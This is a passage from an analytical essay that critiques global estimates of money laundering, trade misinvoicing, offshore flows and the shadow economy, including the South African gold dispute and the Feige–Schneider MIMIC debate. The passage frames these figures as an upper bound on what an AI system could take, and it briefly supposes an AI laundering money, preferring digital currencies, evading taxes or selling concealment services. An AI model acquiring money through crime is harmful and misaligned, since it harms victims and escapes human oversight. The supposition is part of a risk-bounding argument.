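The breakdown gives some reason to suspect that the assumed part is large. Verafin's separate estimate of fraud losses, which police forces count afresh each year, grew by 9.2 percent a year. Verafin's estimates for drug trafficking and human trafficking grew by 17.1 percent and 23.5 percent a year, although neither is regularly measured worldwide. The drug estimate rose by about $290 billion in two years, to $1.1 trillion. That level is also high compared with Pietschmann and Walker's range of $200 billion to $400 billion for the late 2000s,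 which would be $400 billion to $800 billion today if drug sales had kept pace with world GDP.

Drugs, human trafficking and terrorist financing make up about $1.6 trillion of the total. The remaining $2.8 trillion is labeled "other" and covers organized crime, fraud, corruption and more. Verafin also mentions tax evasion and sanctions evasion when describing the total. Tax evasion can more than triple a total, as the American estimates showed, so the $4.4 trillion does not measure what criminals take from victims or customers.

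The estimate could be too high because it combines money laundering with the proceeds of the underlying crimes, which risks counting the same money twice. Its laundering figures also measure money flowing both into and out of the banking system, so $100 that a launderer deposits and later withdraws could appear as $200. But the estimate could be too low because those figures leave out cash that criminals move physically and anything they move in digital currencies, which an AI system might well prefer to a bank. The model also omits six countries and territories, including Russia and Iran, for lack of reliable data.

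Other vendors produce similar totals, but their estimates for individual countries differ more. Napier AI's *AI AML Index 2025-2026* puts laundering at 2.5 percent of GDP in the United States and 4.5 percent in Germany. Ferwerda and colleagues estimated 1.4 and 1.8 percent for 2014, even with throughflows included. Germany's share may have changed in a decade, but it seems unlikely to have grown to two and a half times its 2014 level.

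### Where the $6 trillion came from

In October 2026 the Indonesian newspaper article *Ekonomi Ilegal Capai US$6 Triliun, Lampaui PDB Negara G7* (Harian Jogja, 2026) gave a still larger figure. It reported that the world's illegal economy reached $6 trillion in 2025, more than the GDP of any G7 country except the United States. The newspaper took this from a report on criminal hubs in Southeast Asia by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. According to Kiripost's *Sihanoukville and Poipet Among Four Criminal Hubs in Southeast Asia*, the EU-ASEAN Business Council commissioned the report. The figure itself came from the International Coalition Against Illicit Economies (ICAIE), an advocacy group.

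In its spring 2026 press release *The Dark Side of Illicit Economies*, ICAIE also estimates the illegal economy without measuring it, by applying the IMF's 2 to 5 percent to a world GDP of $117 trillion. Five percent of that is $5.85 trillion, which rounds to $6 trillion. ICAIE says it does not know how the IMF arrived at the percentages, but a few sentences later it calls $6 trillion "generally accepted" and suggests that the real amount could be much greater.

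So the number printed in October 2026 was Camdessus's 1998 range multiplied by a newer GDP figure. ICAIE wrote "up to" $6 trillion, but the newspaper gave $6 trillion as the estimate. The newspaper also presented it as the value of the illegal economy, although ICAIE's percentages referred to money laundering. The article equates $6 trillion with 2 to 5 percent of world GDP, but only the top of that range is close to $6 trillion. The bottom is $2.3 trillion, about the GDP of Canada.

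ICAIE's earlier *Illicit Trade is Emerging as a Top 5 World Economy* (2024) gave a range of $3 trillion to $5 trillion, using a world GDP of $105 trillion. World GDP growth and rounding explain all of the increase of about $1 trillion in the top of the group's range between 2024 and 2026. The lower figure of $3 trillion is puzzling, since 2 percent of $105 trillion is $2.1 trillion.

### Reuter and Ferwerda on whether to estimate at all

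Reuter objects that such totals are neither credible nor useful, partly because of their sources. Experts have little to base their answers on, and criminal justice statistics cover only the cases authorities discover. The Australian study had both problems.

Reuter's argument that the total is a poor target would hold even if the estimates were perfect. Governments fight laundering to reduce the crimes behind it, along with terrorism and the looting of states by their rulers. If they judged agencies by the volume of laundering, the agencies would have a reason to pursue the easiest money instead of the most harmful. Reuter concludes that estimating the total is "a diversion of attention".

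Ferwerda replies that researchers should start with the question that matters, then ask how hard it is to answer. A government deciding where to spend a limited budget needs some idea of how large each problem is, and without some measure of laundering, nobody can tell whether a policy reduced it. Estimating the total can also teach researchers other things, and Ferwerda thinks the real value of the 2020 simulation may be its limited evidence about which countries launderers choose.

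Ferwerda compares laundering estimates with unemployment statistics. Researchers began developing those statistics in 1880 but had no widely accepted methods until the late 1930s. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because surveys will not work on launderers even after more years of trial and error. Statisticians can ask people whether they have a job, and most people have no strong reason to lie.

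Ferwerda also compares the laundering totals to the length of a coastline, which grows as the ruler gets shorter because a short ruler follows more of the bays. Nobody can give the one true length, but Britain clearly has more coast than the Netherlands. The comparison fits perhaps better than Ferwerda intended, since the totals grow similarly with the number of border crossings the modeler assumes. But unlike a surveyor measuring a coast, a modeler can't inspect the world's laundered money to check whether the estimate of proceeds was sound.

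Reuter's argument is stronger on policy for now. For example, nobody should use Verafin's figure of 19.2 percent annual growth to judge anti-laundering measures. Ferwerda's argument matters more for setting an upper reference, because that figure only has to be roughly the right size and unlikely to be far too low.

The models' totals are close enough for this purpose once they refer to the same year. The 2020 simulation's $899 billion was 1.2 percent of world GDP, a share that would be about $1.4 trillion in 2025. Verafin's figure is $4.4 trillion and ICAIE's is $6 trillion, a little over four times the lowest. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because they share many sources, and an error in their common assumptions about criminal proceeds would affect them all. Still, the higher figures tend to overcount, so $6 trillion a year is a generous allowance for what human criminals now launder,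 and using it favours the argument about AI.

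## Judging trade misinvoicing and offshore flow estimates

The laundering models start from crimes, but U4's *Using datasets of licit financial movement to estimate illicit financial flows* points out that most estimates of illicit financial flows rely on anomalies in data about lawful transactions. These estimates also run to trillions of dollars a year. For the argument about AI, it matters whether those trillions come on top of the laundering totals and whether an outsider could take any of them.

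### Comparing two records of one shipment

Traders misinvoice when they state a false price, quantity or type of goods on an invoice. An exporter who sells goods for $100 but declares $80 can leave $20 abroad, hidden from the tax office and the central bank. Importers overstate the price to move money abroad, or understate it to pay less customs duty.

The exporting and importing countries both record the shipment, so researchers can compare the two records. This is the mirror method. UNCTAD's *Trade Misinvoicing in Primary Commodities in Developing Countries* traces the principle to a work by Ferraris from 1885, and its use for detecting false invoices to the economist Jagdish Bhagwati in the 1960s. Ndikumana and Boyce (2019), in *Magnitudes and Mechanisms of Capital Flight*, give the calculation for exports, which in simplified notation is:

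Gap = M − (1 + f) × X

X is the export value recorded by the exporting country, M is the import value recorded by its partner, and f is an allowance for freight and insurance, which import values usually include and export values do not. A positive gap suggests that the exporter understated the price, and a negative gap suggests that the exporter overstated it.

In 2018 the IMF, whose trade statistics many of these studies use, cut its standard allowance from 10 to 6 percent for data from 2000 onwards. Suppose a country records exports of $100 and its partner records imports of $112. With a 10 percent allowance, the expected import value is $110 and the gap is $2. With a 6 percent allowance, the expected value is $106 and the gap is $6, so the apparent fraud triples although the recorded trade is the same.

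No single shipping allowance suits all goods. Forstater (2017), in *Gaps in Trade Data ≠ Criminal Money Laundering*, gives the example of iron ore that sold for about $60 a ton at a Chinese port after a voyage costing $9. The true export price was $51. Adding the method's 10 percent allowance gives an expected import value of $56.10, so exports appear to be understated by about 8 percent. The error is in the opposite direction for copper, which sold for about $5,000 a ton and cost tens of dollars to ship. If shipping cost $50, the import value would be $5,050 instead of the expected $5,500, and the exporter would appear to have overstated the price by 9 percent.

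### When the gaps run both ways

Much of the disagreement about totals comes from how researchers add up positive and negative gaps. Suppose a Swiss trading company buys $100 of copper in Zambia, stores it in a customs warehouse and sells it to a German factory. Zambia's customs office enters Switzerland as the destination, Swiss statistics never include the copper, and Germany records an import from Zambia. Ignoring freight, the records look like this:

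| Zambia's trade with | Recorded exports | Partner's recorded imports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Germany | $0 | $100 | +$100 |

Nobody has cheated, and the net gap is zero. But a researcher who counts only the positive gap finds $100 of understated exports, and one who adds the absolute values of both gaps finds $200 of misinvoicing.

Baker's group, Global Financial Integrity (GFI), used to count gaps in one direction and set the others to zero. According to Forstater, GFI compared subtracting those other gaps to "the concept of net crime". The argument has some force, because if one company understates its exports by $100 and another overstates by $100, there are two frauds, and a net figure shows neither. However, a gross figure also adds up innocent mismatches that would cancel in a net one. Goods that leave port in December and arrive in January create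 a gap in each of two years. Two customs offices that put the same machine under different product codes create two gaps in the same year.

Ndikumana and Boyce's results for South Africa from 2000 to 2018 vary widely depending on whether understated imports are subtracted from understated exports or added to them. In the IMF's data, exports appear understated by $484 billion and imports by $213 billion, which gives $271 billion if subtracted and $698 billion if added. The UN's Comtrade database gives a net figure of $411 billion for the same trade. For their main estimate, Ndikumana and Boyce compare South Africa's records only with those of advanced economies and scale up the result, which gives $134 billion for 1998 to 2018.

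### Global Financial Integrity's latest totals

Global Financial Integrity (GFI) now publishes its estimates region by region. *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Europe (2013–2022)* (2026) defines the value gap as the absolute difference between the two countries' records, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of canceling out. *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in the Western Hemisphere (2013–2022)* (2026) describes the method in more detail. GFI compares records for each pair of countries, each year and each detailed product code in Comtrade. It removes freight and insurance costs with a model instead of a flat rate, an improvement on the older studies. It also generally drops shipments that appear in only one country's records.

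That last filter would remove the Zambian copper if Switzerland recorded no copper from Zambia that year. If a small part of the copper had stayed in Switzerland, both countries would have a record, and GFI would count the difference between them.

| Region | Value gap | Average share of trade |
|---|---|---|
| Developing Asia | $1.69 trillion in 2022 | about a fifth in many countries |
| Western Hemisphere | $473 billion in 2022, $3.64 trillion over 2013–2022 | 20.6% |
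| Developing Europe | over $1 trillion each for Turkey and Poland over 2013–2022 | 23.0% |

The regional totals can't be added to get a world total, because a gap between Mexican and Chinese records is counted in both regions. An earlier GFI report covered 134 developing countries and found $1.6 trillion in trade misinvoicing in 2018, according to Financial Nigeria's *New report identifies $1.6 trillion in trade misinvoicing*. Of this, $835 billion was in trade with advanced economies. The rest was in trade between developing countries, where neither side's record is a very good check on the other.

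The ten highest-ranked countries in developing Europe all have gaps of 23 to 26 percent of trade, though they include Poland, an EU member, as well as Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. If fraud caused most of the gaps, they should vary with taxes, currency controls and the honesty of customs officers, which differ a great deal among these countries. GFI reads the clustering as a sign of "broader structural vulnerabilities", but a simpler explanation is that detailed trade records always disagree by about a fifth. GFI could test this by running the same calculation on trade between, say, Denmark and Sweden.

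At least one of the published totals must be wrong. GFI puts the Western Hemisphere's gap with advanced economies at about $210 billion over the decade, but the same passage lists gaps of more than $100 billion for Peru, nearly $100 billion for Chile and over $90 billion for Argentina. Those three gaps alone add up to more than the regional total, and the gaps for Mexico and Brazil are each much larger than any of them.

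GFI also describes its numbers differently from report to report. The Western Hemisphere report calls the $473 billion "illicit trade outflows" and says the method probably gives a lower bound. An absolute difference has no direction, though, so it can't measure outflows. Global Financial Integrity's *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Asia (2013–2022)* more reasonably treats value gaps as "risk indicators" that help governments decide what to investigate, "rather than as precise measurements of criminal proceeds".

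### Objections to reading gaps as fraud

Economists have made most of these objections for decades. In *Measuring Illicit Financial Flows*, Carbonnier and Mehrotra cite critics from De Wulf in 1981 to Nitsch in 2016. These critics argue that mirror estimates are inflated because they ignore lawful causes of mismatches, such as shipping costs and goods that pass through a trading hub. *Illicit financial flows and the Global South*, a review for the UN University's development institute, concludes that the method "suffers from doubtful assumptions". The UN statisticians who run Comtrade warn users that one country's imports do not match its partner's exports, partly because of differences in valuation, timing and the goods each country leaves out.

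GFI has accepted some of this criticism. *Illicit Financial Flows and Trade Misinvoicing* (Forstater 2017) compares GFI's 2015 and 2017 reports. For South Africa and Zambia, GFI stopped comparing records partner by partner and instead compared each country's total with the world's. This change and a correction for double counting cut South Africa's estimate from $21 billion to $7 billion a year and Zambia's from $3 billion to $160 million. GFI also found that official Indian statistics included large gold exports to Switzerland that it had counted as misinvoiced, and it cut its estimate of outflows from India by 85 percent. Africa's total fell from $60 billion to $32 billion a year, although the estimates for Sudan, Algeria and Egypt rose.

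allAfrica reports that GFI's 2026 study of Africa again gives a large figure for South Africa, a gap of $478 billion over ten years, or nearly $48 billion a year. The years and the definition differ from those of 2017, but an estimate that can move from $21 billion to $7 billion to $48 billion mostly reflects the choice of method.

### The dispute over South African gold

In July 2016 UNCTAD published a study by Ndikumana of commodity exports from five developing countries. Its press release, *Some countries losing up to 67% of commodity exports to misinvoicing*, put the under-invoicing of South African gold between 2000 and 2014 at $78.2 billion, or 67 percent of all gold exports. The study went further and described "a case of pure smuggling of gold out of the country".

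The South African Revenue Service replied that the statistics were wrong. *Trade misinvoicing* (Forstater 2016) reports that the Revenue Service counted $124.1 billion of gold exports over the period, while the original study had found $34.5 billion. The difference of about $90 billion is larger than the alleged smuggling.

South Africa's recorded gold exports didn't match its partners' recorded imports, mostly because the two sides classified the gold differently. Statisticians call gold "monetary" when central banks and similar authorities hold it as a reserve asset, and "non-monetary" otherwise. Until 2011 South Africa classified most of its gold exports as monetary, which kept them out of Comtrade, while the buyers recorded the same gold as non-monetary imports. From 2011 the exports appeared in the data without a destination, so they still couldn't be matched to any partner's imports.

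UNCTAD at first stood by the data and softened the meaning of "misinvoicing". In August 2016 it wrote that it used the word without "attributing blame or making any specific accusations". Forstater objected that misinvoicing is a form of customs fraud and that the word has no neutral sense. South Africa's statistician-general, Pali Lehohla, told the trade finance magazine GTR that Ndikumana had reached "very profound conclusions without any evidence that it is fraud" (*Tempers flare over UN misinvoicing study*).

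Ndikumana argued that error could not explain the gold gap, because mistakes should make records too high in some years and too low in others, averaging out to about zero, but the gap persisted year after year. This reasoning works for random mistakes, such as typing errors, but not for a difference in rules, because if two countries classify the same gold differently, their records will differ in the same direction every year.

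UNCTAD issued a revised study in December 2016. In a question-and-answer page, *Significant discrepancies remain in commodity trading data* (2016), UNCTAD's commodities research chief, Janvier Nkurunziza, conceded that nobody could know for certain why the discrepancies existed. He still argued that they were too large to come from simple human error or differences in method. Forstater called this circular, since the gold case had just shown that a difference in method could produce a very large gap.

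The revised study covered gold only up to 2010, which reduced the estimate to $57.1 billion. Ndikumana refused to combine monetary and non-monetary gold because that would compare "apples and oranges". Forstater answered that the bars are physically the same and that a country can reclassify them on paper. Britain did so in 2011, which raised its recorded imports from outside the EU by 10 percent.

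For Zambian copper, the revision dealt with the Swiss trading problem by removing Switzerland from the calculation. This kept Germany's record of transactions like the one in the table above but removed Zambia's, and the result changed from $17.3 billion of overstated exports to $14.5 billion of understated exports.

UNCTAD also had a fair complaint about the official data. After the first version came out, South Africa's trade department raised its figure for gold exports from about $34 billion to $62 billion and merged the two kinds of gold from 2011 onwards. Even the new figure was half the Revenue Service's. Researchers who rely on official data can't be expected to guess which of a government's series is complete, but they should ask before alleging smuggling.

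The most detailed check is *A review of the UNCTAD report on trade misinvoicing* (2017) by Eunomix, a consultancy that the South African Chamber of Mines hired. It used other South African sources and reduced the gold gap from $78.2 billion to $19.5 billion, or $9.8 billion after allowing the usual 10 percent for freight. Minerals Council South Africa, the mining industry's association, attributes the remainder to gold that countries such as Ghana and Mali send to a refinery near Johannesburg. Importers may record the refined gold as South African, while South Africa doesn't count it among its own exports.

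Eunomix's other results were more mixed. The gap for silver and platinum fell from $24 billion to $15 billion, partly because Comtrade listed almost no platinum exports for 2000 and 2002. The gap for iron ore grew when Eunomix used the alternative South African data.

The mining companies had an interest in the outcome, but the central facts about gold came from the Revenue Service and the Reserve Bank. UNCTAD's head, Mukhisa Kituyi, admitted in February 2017 that it had been a mistake "to blankly generalise" from discrepancies to misinvoicing. He also told Fin24 (2017) that criticism of the study did not change the fact that misinvoicing was taking place. When the Chamber of Mines' *UNCTAD should withdraw fatally flawed report* (2017) appeared that August, UNCTAD tweeted that it stood by its "landmark" study.

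GFI's economist Matthew Salomon defended the method more generally in an interview with the newspaper City Press, carried by Fin24 (2017). He said that faulty data from one country do not discredit the mirror method, which is meant to give a "rough and illustrative global estimate", and that researchers should account for the lawful explanations one by one and then examine what is left. This is a good way to use the method, but in the South African case the critics did most of that work.

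In their later paper, revised in 2021, Ndikumana and Boyce quote a Reserve Bank note that confirms the misclassification before 2011, but they object that large discrepancies continued afterwards. Their own table suggests that gaps in the gold data explain these discrepancies. Comtrade shows $60 billion of gold exports for South Africa from 2000 to 2018, but nearly $56 billion of that has no stated destination. The $60 billion is also about half of what the Revenue Service had counted by 2014, so it still appears to leave out most of the gold.

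The critics are right about most of the $78.2 billion. The $9.8 billion that Eunomix could not match, about an eighth of the original claim or $650 million a year, may include some smuggling. South African gold is an unusually bad case, so it would be wrong to divide every mirror estimate by eight, but the case shows that record-keeping can account for almost all of a gap of tens of billions of dollars.

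### Better data and the UN indicator

Researchers looking for false prices now prefer records of individual shipments. A price filter, for example, flags any shipment priced outside the normal range for its product. GTR mentions one American study that found vitamin E imported at more than $30,000 a kilogram. The price could reflect fraud, a rare product or a misplaced decimal point. Carbonnier and Mehrotra note a similar difficulty with gold, since a single customs code covers material that is from 2 percent to over 90 percent gold.

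The best evidence of misinvoicing links abnormal prices to a motive. Carbonnier and Mehrotra report that abnormal pricing of commodity imports rises by about 0.3 percent when the tax difference between Switzerland and a supplier country grows by one percentage point. Results like this establish that misinvoicing happens and that taxes are one reason for it, but they don't provide a world total.

Under the UN's indicator for illicit flows (Sustainable Development Goal indicator 16.4.1), national statisticians are supposed to measure the activities that generate or move illicit money. UNCTAD's *Illicit financial flows* lists separate series for inward and outward flows. If a country reported $50 of each, the two series would show both amounts, while a net estimate would be zero and a GFI-style estimate would be $100 with no direction.

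UNCTAD has published guidelines for measuring tax and commercial flows, and a project to help countries measure and curb illicit flows runs from 2023 to 2026, but the indicator still has no official data. Meanwhile, UNCTAD has continued to use the older partner-gap method. Its *Economic Development in Africa Report 2020* applied the method to Comtrade data and estimated at least $40 billion in illicit outflows through valuable, lightweight commodities.

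### Abnormal flows to tax havens

A newer method uses financial flows instead of trade in goods. *Estimating the Scale of Illicit Financial Flows* (Coll Sol, Cuenda García and colleagues, 2026) uses a gravity model to predict how much money should move between each pair of countries. It labels what the model can't explain "abnormal", then uses a random forest, a machine learning technique, to find which country characteristics are associated with abnormal flows. Tax haven status and strong financial secrecy were among the most important.

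An estimated $2.8 trillion of abnormal flows went to tax havens in 2023, mostly in Europe. Governments lost a little over $60 billion in tax as a result, about 2 percent of the flow.

The two numbers are compatible because governments mostly tax income, and moving money is not income. Suppose an owner moves $100 to a haven, earns 5 percent on it and hides the earnings from a tax office that would have taken 40 percent. The flow is $100, the hidden income is $5 and the lost tax is $2. (The rates are invented, and the loss would be larger if the $100 itself were untaxed income.)

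The $2.8 trillion is a residual, so it includes whatever the model leaves out. A pension fund that invests through a haven because its partners already have an office there would look abnormal without evading anything. The random forest result makes it more likely that tax and secrecy explain much of the total, but it can't identify which payments were made for those reasons. The total is about 2.7 percent of world GDP, but it doesn't support Camdessus's range, because the money is mostly not criminal income.

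Most members of Coll Sol's team work for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens. In September 2026 the group launched a tracker of illicit flows by country. Its *Europe-on-Europe tax pillaging revealed by new tracker* reports that $673 billion a year leaves European countries to escape tax, 56 percent of it for other European countries. It puts Europe's lost tax at $100 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of $60 billion for the whole world. Perhaps the larger figure includes more of the tax that multinationals save by shifting profits, but quoting the two together requires care.

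Estimates of offshore wealth give a sense of the stock behind these flows. Carbonnier and Mehrotra cite an estimate by the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, that about $12 trillion of financial wealth was held offshore in 2021. About 90 percent of offshore wealth was undeclared before banks began automatically reporting foreign customers to their home tax offices. By 2022 the undeclared share was a little over a quarter, or roughly $3 trillion. Coll Sol and colleagues find that abnormal flows to secretive places increased under the same reporting rules. Both findings could be true if some owners declared their money and others moved it to places that share less information.

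### Who could collect this money

Like the profits that multinationals shift, almost all of the money in these estimates already belongs to the people who move it. An AI system couldn't take 1 percent of the world's misinvoicing the way it might take 1 percent of the world's online fraud, because misinvoicing has no pool of victims or customers to draw on. It could steal from an offshore account, but that would be ordinary theft, limited by the bank's and the owner's defenses.

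Some misinvoicing does launder drug money and other criminal income, but the laundering totals are meant to cover that money already.

An AI system could also run a trading company and underpay its taxes, but the most it could gain from evasion is the tax it owes. For example, it would have to earn $100 million in lawful profit, taxed at 25 percent, before it could save $25 million by evading all of the tax.

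The remaining possibility is to sell help to people who hide money. Owners who want to avoid tax won't knowingly pay more for help than they save, so the lost tax is a rough ceiling on what all such helpers together can charge. On the figures above, that ceiling is $60 billion to $100 billion a year, and banks, lawyers and accountants already compete for the business. Owners hiding money from courts or creditors might pay more.

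The trillions in misinvoiced trade and abnormal flows therefore add nothing to the allowance of $6 trillion a year for laundered money.

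## Using the shadow economy as an outer bound

The allowance of $6 trillion a year comes from estimates of crime that share many of the same weaknesses. A reader who distrusts all of them might instead use the total income that people hide from the authorities. Criminals hide their income, so this total should include it and be at least as large. If economists could measure the total, they would have an upper limit on criminal income without needing to know how much came from drugs or fraud.

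The usual measure of hidden activity is the shadow economy. Most of it is lawful work, such as building, cleaning or farming, that people don't declare because they want to avoid taxes or regulations. *Shadow economy exposed* (2025), a study by the accounting and consulting firm EY, estimates it at 11.8 percent of world GDP in 2023, or about $12 trillion, which is twice the allowance. This figure would be a safe upper bound if the measurement were sound and included all criminal income.

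### Estimating hidden income from cash

People who hide income often ask for cash, which leaves no record. The currency demand approach therefore estimates hidden income from any cash beyond what the declared economy seems to need. Edgar Feige (2016), in *Reflections on the Meaning and Measurement of Unobserved Economies*, credits Phillip Cagan with the idea. Cash's share of Americans' money rose during the Second World War, although economists had expected Americans to use less cash over time. Cagan blamed tax evasion and estimated unreported income in 1945 at 9 to 10 percent of GDP.

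Later versions mostly follow Vito Tanzi. An economist first fits an equation that predicts cash holdings from ordinary influences, such as income, interest rates and payment habits, and from reasons to hide income, such as taxes and regulation. The economist then uses the equation to estimate how much cash people would have held if taxes had stayed at a low base level, and counts anything above that as shadow cash. Finally, the economist multiplies the shadow cash by its velocity, the income that each dollar supports in a year.

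Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion and its people hold $100 billion in cash. The equation predicts $80 billion at the base level of taxes, so the remaining $20 billion is counted as shadow cash. If each dollar of shadow cash supports $5 of income a year, hidden income is $100 billion, or 10 percent of GDP. If each dollar supports $8, hidden income is 16 percent of GDP. If half of the $20 billion is savings held as cash, the 10 percent estimate falls to 5 percent.

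Nobody can observe the velocity of hidden cash, so economists usually assume that it equals the velocity of other money. *Shadow Economies Around the World*, an IMF working paper by Medina and Schneider (2018), calls that assumption arbitrary. It also questions the common assumption that there was no shadow economy in the base year, and points out that some hidden deals don't use cash.

### How MIMIC turns an index into a percentage

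The other main method is MIMIC, short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". It treats the shadow economy as a hidden quantity H with causes and symptoms that economists can observe. A small version looks like this:

H = a × taxes + b × regulation + c × unemployment + error

cash = d × H + error

official employment = e × H + error

The software finds the weights a to e that best reproduce the observed correlations between the causes and the symptoms. Because H has no unit and no natural direction, the researcher must fix one symptom weight in advance, usually at 1 or −1. Putting each year's taxes, regulation and unemployment into the first equation then gives an index of H.

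An index can show that the shadow economy shrank by a tenth, but not whether it shrank from 10 percent of GDP or from 30. For that, the researcher needs an outside estimate for one year, usually from a currency demand study. If that year is 2000, the formula is:

size in year t = (index in year t ÷ index in 2000) × outside estimate for 2000

Suppose the index is 50 in 2000 and 45 in 2010, and GDP in 2010 is $1,000 billion.

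| Outside estimate for 2000 | Result for 2010 | Hidden income in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | $90 billion |
| 20% | 18% | $180 billion |
| 30% | 27% | $270 billion |

The data on taxes, jobs and cash are the same in every row. Whether the country's shadow economy is put at $90 billion or $270 billion depends only on the outside estimate, and a ceiling depends on that figure.

### Global estimates from 12 to 31 percent

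Medina and Schneider's 2018 paper applied MIMIC to 158 countries and found that the shadow economy averaged 31.9 percent of GDP from 1991 to 2015. *Shedding Light on the Shadow Economy* (Medina and Schneider, 2019) updates the estimates to 2017 for 157 countries and gives an average of 30.9 percent. Country averages range from 6.4 percent in Switzerland and 7.6 percent in the United States to 62.9 percent in Bolivia. The overall average fell by 6.8 percentage points over the period.

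Multiplying 30.9 percent by world GDP would be a mistake, because the average gives Bolivia the same weight as the United States. EY's average for 131 countries in 2023 is 19.3 percent with equal weights, but 11.8 percent when larger economies count for more. Business Forum's *Romania's informal economy falls short of global average* (2025) mixes the two. Romania's 13.1 percent is below the equally weighted average, which matches the headline, and slightly above the weighted one, which matches the text.

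EY used the currency demand approach without MIMIC. Its estimates are lower than Medina and Schneider's, even though its definition includes drug production and selling, which they try to leave out. For Romania, EY estimates the shadow economy at 19.5 percent of GDP in 2013 and 15.1 percent in 2019, while Schneider's MIMIC figure for 2017 is 26.3 percent. EY also finds that the shadow economy shrank in 119 of the 131 countries after 2000, but its share of world GDP fell only from 12.0 to 11.8 percent because countries with large shadow economies grew faster than the rest.

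An older forecast is much higher. *Emerging from the shadows, the shadow economy to 2025*, by the international accountancy body ACCA, put the shadow economy at 23 percent of world GDP in 2011 and projected 21 percent for 2025. At a world GDP of $117 trillion, the difference between 21 and 11.8 percent is about $11 trillion, nearly twice the whole allowance for laundered money.

The newest figures cover only the Baltic states and come from surveys of company managers. SSE Riga's *Latvia's shadow economy remains high* (2026) puts the shadow economy in 2025 at 20.8 percent of GDP in Estonia, 21.8 percent in Latvia and 23.6 percent in Lithuania.

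### Breusch's and Feige's criticisms

In *Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models*, the econometrician Trevor Breusch (2005) examined three MIMIC studies, two of them by Schneider and a co-author, and concluded that the method was "unfit for the purpose". According to Feige, Breusch found undocumented changes to the data that made the results depend on the units of measurement. Giles and Tedds, who wrote the third study, on Canada, accepted that its estimates of the shadow economy's size did not hold up. Dell'Anno and Schneider (2006) defended the method in *Estimating the underground economy by using MIMIC models*.

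Feige renewed the criticism in a 2016 follow-up paper, *Professor Schneider's Shadow Economy*. The part that matters most for setting a ceiling concerns the outside estimates. Feige calculates that they account for more than 98 percent of the variation in Schneider's results for 162 countries, and MIMIC for less than 2 percent. Medina and Schneider report a very similar split, 97 to 98 percent, from a newer model that combines the two methods. So both sides have evidence that a MIMIC table is mostly a currency demand table with small adjustments.

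Feige spent years asking where the 162 outside estimates came from. Schneider eventually sent lists of sources, but some of the sources were newer than the numbers, such as a 2009 study listed as the source of a value for Cameroon that was in print by 2004. Schneider (2016), in *Comment on Feige's Paper*, insists that the documentation was adequate and that many researchers have received the data. But when the researcher Marie-Astrid Maenhout tried to rebuild part of the study from the published description, using Schneider's own outside estimates, the result for Australia in 2006 was a shadow economy of −242 percent of GDP.

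In 2010 Schneider and two co-authors reported that shadow economies had grown almost everywhere since 1999, then issued a corrected version reporting that shadow economies had shrunk almost everywhere. Schneider attributes the reversal to a sign error involving unemployment in an Excel file. Feige replies that the index for 98 developing countries did not include unemployment, yet their trends also reversed. He suspects the cause was a constant that the team added to make the index positive.

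Adding a constant to the index can reverse the trend. Suppose the index rises from −5 in 2000 to −4 in 2006 and the outside estimate is 30 percent. The formula gives 30 × (−4 ÷ −5) = 24 percent, so the estimate falls. If we add 10 to both index values, it gives 30 × (6 ÷ 5) = 36 percent, so it rises. But Feige also shows that the two versions were exact mirror images in every country, and a single constant would produce that only if every country had the same index in 2000. A sign error therefore seems more likely, though apparently not the one Schneider described.

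The two also disagree about taxes. Schneider usually fixes the weight on official GDP at −1, on the theory that hidden work draws people away from declared work, and finds that higher taxes enlarge the shadow economy. With a weight of +1, he would find from the same data that higher taxes shrink it. Schneider replies that fixing the weight on cash at +1 leads to the usual finding about taxes without any assumption about GDP. The disagreement matters a lot for tax policy but much less for the size of the total.

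Schneider puts the margin of error at plus or minus 15 percent of each estimate, so an estimate of 30 percent would mean a range of 25.5 to 34.5 percent. Feige could find no calculation behind this margin, and it is much narrower than the differences between estimates made with different methods.

### What national statisticians add

Feige prefers the figures of national statistical offices, which try to include hidden production in GDP. The offices compare the supply of each product with its recorded uses, survey businesses and households, and correct tax data for underreporting. Schneider (2021), in *Do Different Estimation Methods Lead to Implausible Differences*, reproduces the adjustments of 16 mostly rich countries for 2011–12, which range from 1 percent of GDP in Norway to 17.5 percent in Italy. The adjustments include some production that nobody hid on purpose, and almost half of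 Austria's corrects gaps in the statistics themselves.

Schneider's definition of the shadow economy includes only part of what these adjustments cover, so his estimates should be smaller than the adjustments. But Feige finds that Schneider's estimates are on average two and a half times as large as the adjustments in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and eight times as large in a group of mostly richer countries.

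Schneider answers that MIMIC estimates also include things that don't belong in the comparison, such as bricks bought legally for undeclared building work. The 2016 reply deducts 20 percent for such materials. The 2021 paper deducts about 35 percent to remove smuggling, do-it-yourself work and help from neighbors as well. The larger deduction lowers Poland's estimate from 24.7 to 16.0 percent, close to the statisticians' 15.4, but leaves Norway's at 9.4 percent, compared with their 1.0.

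Schneider also fairly criticizes the official figures. Hungary's adjustment was 16.0 percent for eight years in a row, and Russia's doubled between 1998 and 2000. Outsiders can't check how the statistical offices reached these numbers. Official figures are also sometimes higher than MIMIC's, as they are in seven of the eight African countries Schneider compares. In Mali, the official figure is 55 percent and MIMIC's is 40. Official figures reported in Asia-Plus' *One third of Uzbekistan's GDP comes from informal and shadow economy* (2025) put the unobserved share of the country's GDP at about a third for the first half of 2025. Unregistered households and traders produced three quarters of that share.

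The ranges Quirk collected in Finance & Development in 1997 show how widely estimates from different methods used to vary. The later figures below come from Feige and Schneider's tables and cover various years between about 2000 and 2012.

| Country | Range in 1997, % of GDP | Later official adjustment | Later MIMIC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4–33 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Italy | 10–33 | 17.5 | 21.4 |
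| United Kingdom | 1–15 | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| Australia | 4–12 | 1.3 | 14.3 |

No estimate of the American shadow economy in these tables is still near 33 percent, and the two Italian figures are fairly close to each other. But for the United States and Australia, the MIMIC estimate is about 11 times the official one in each case.

The American 0.8 percent is probably too low. Feige mentions in the same paper that US statisticians added $1.3 trillion to various income figures in 2011 to correct for misreporting. That was about 8 percent of GDP, close to Schneider's estimate.

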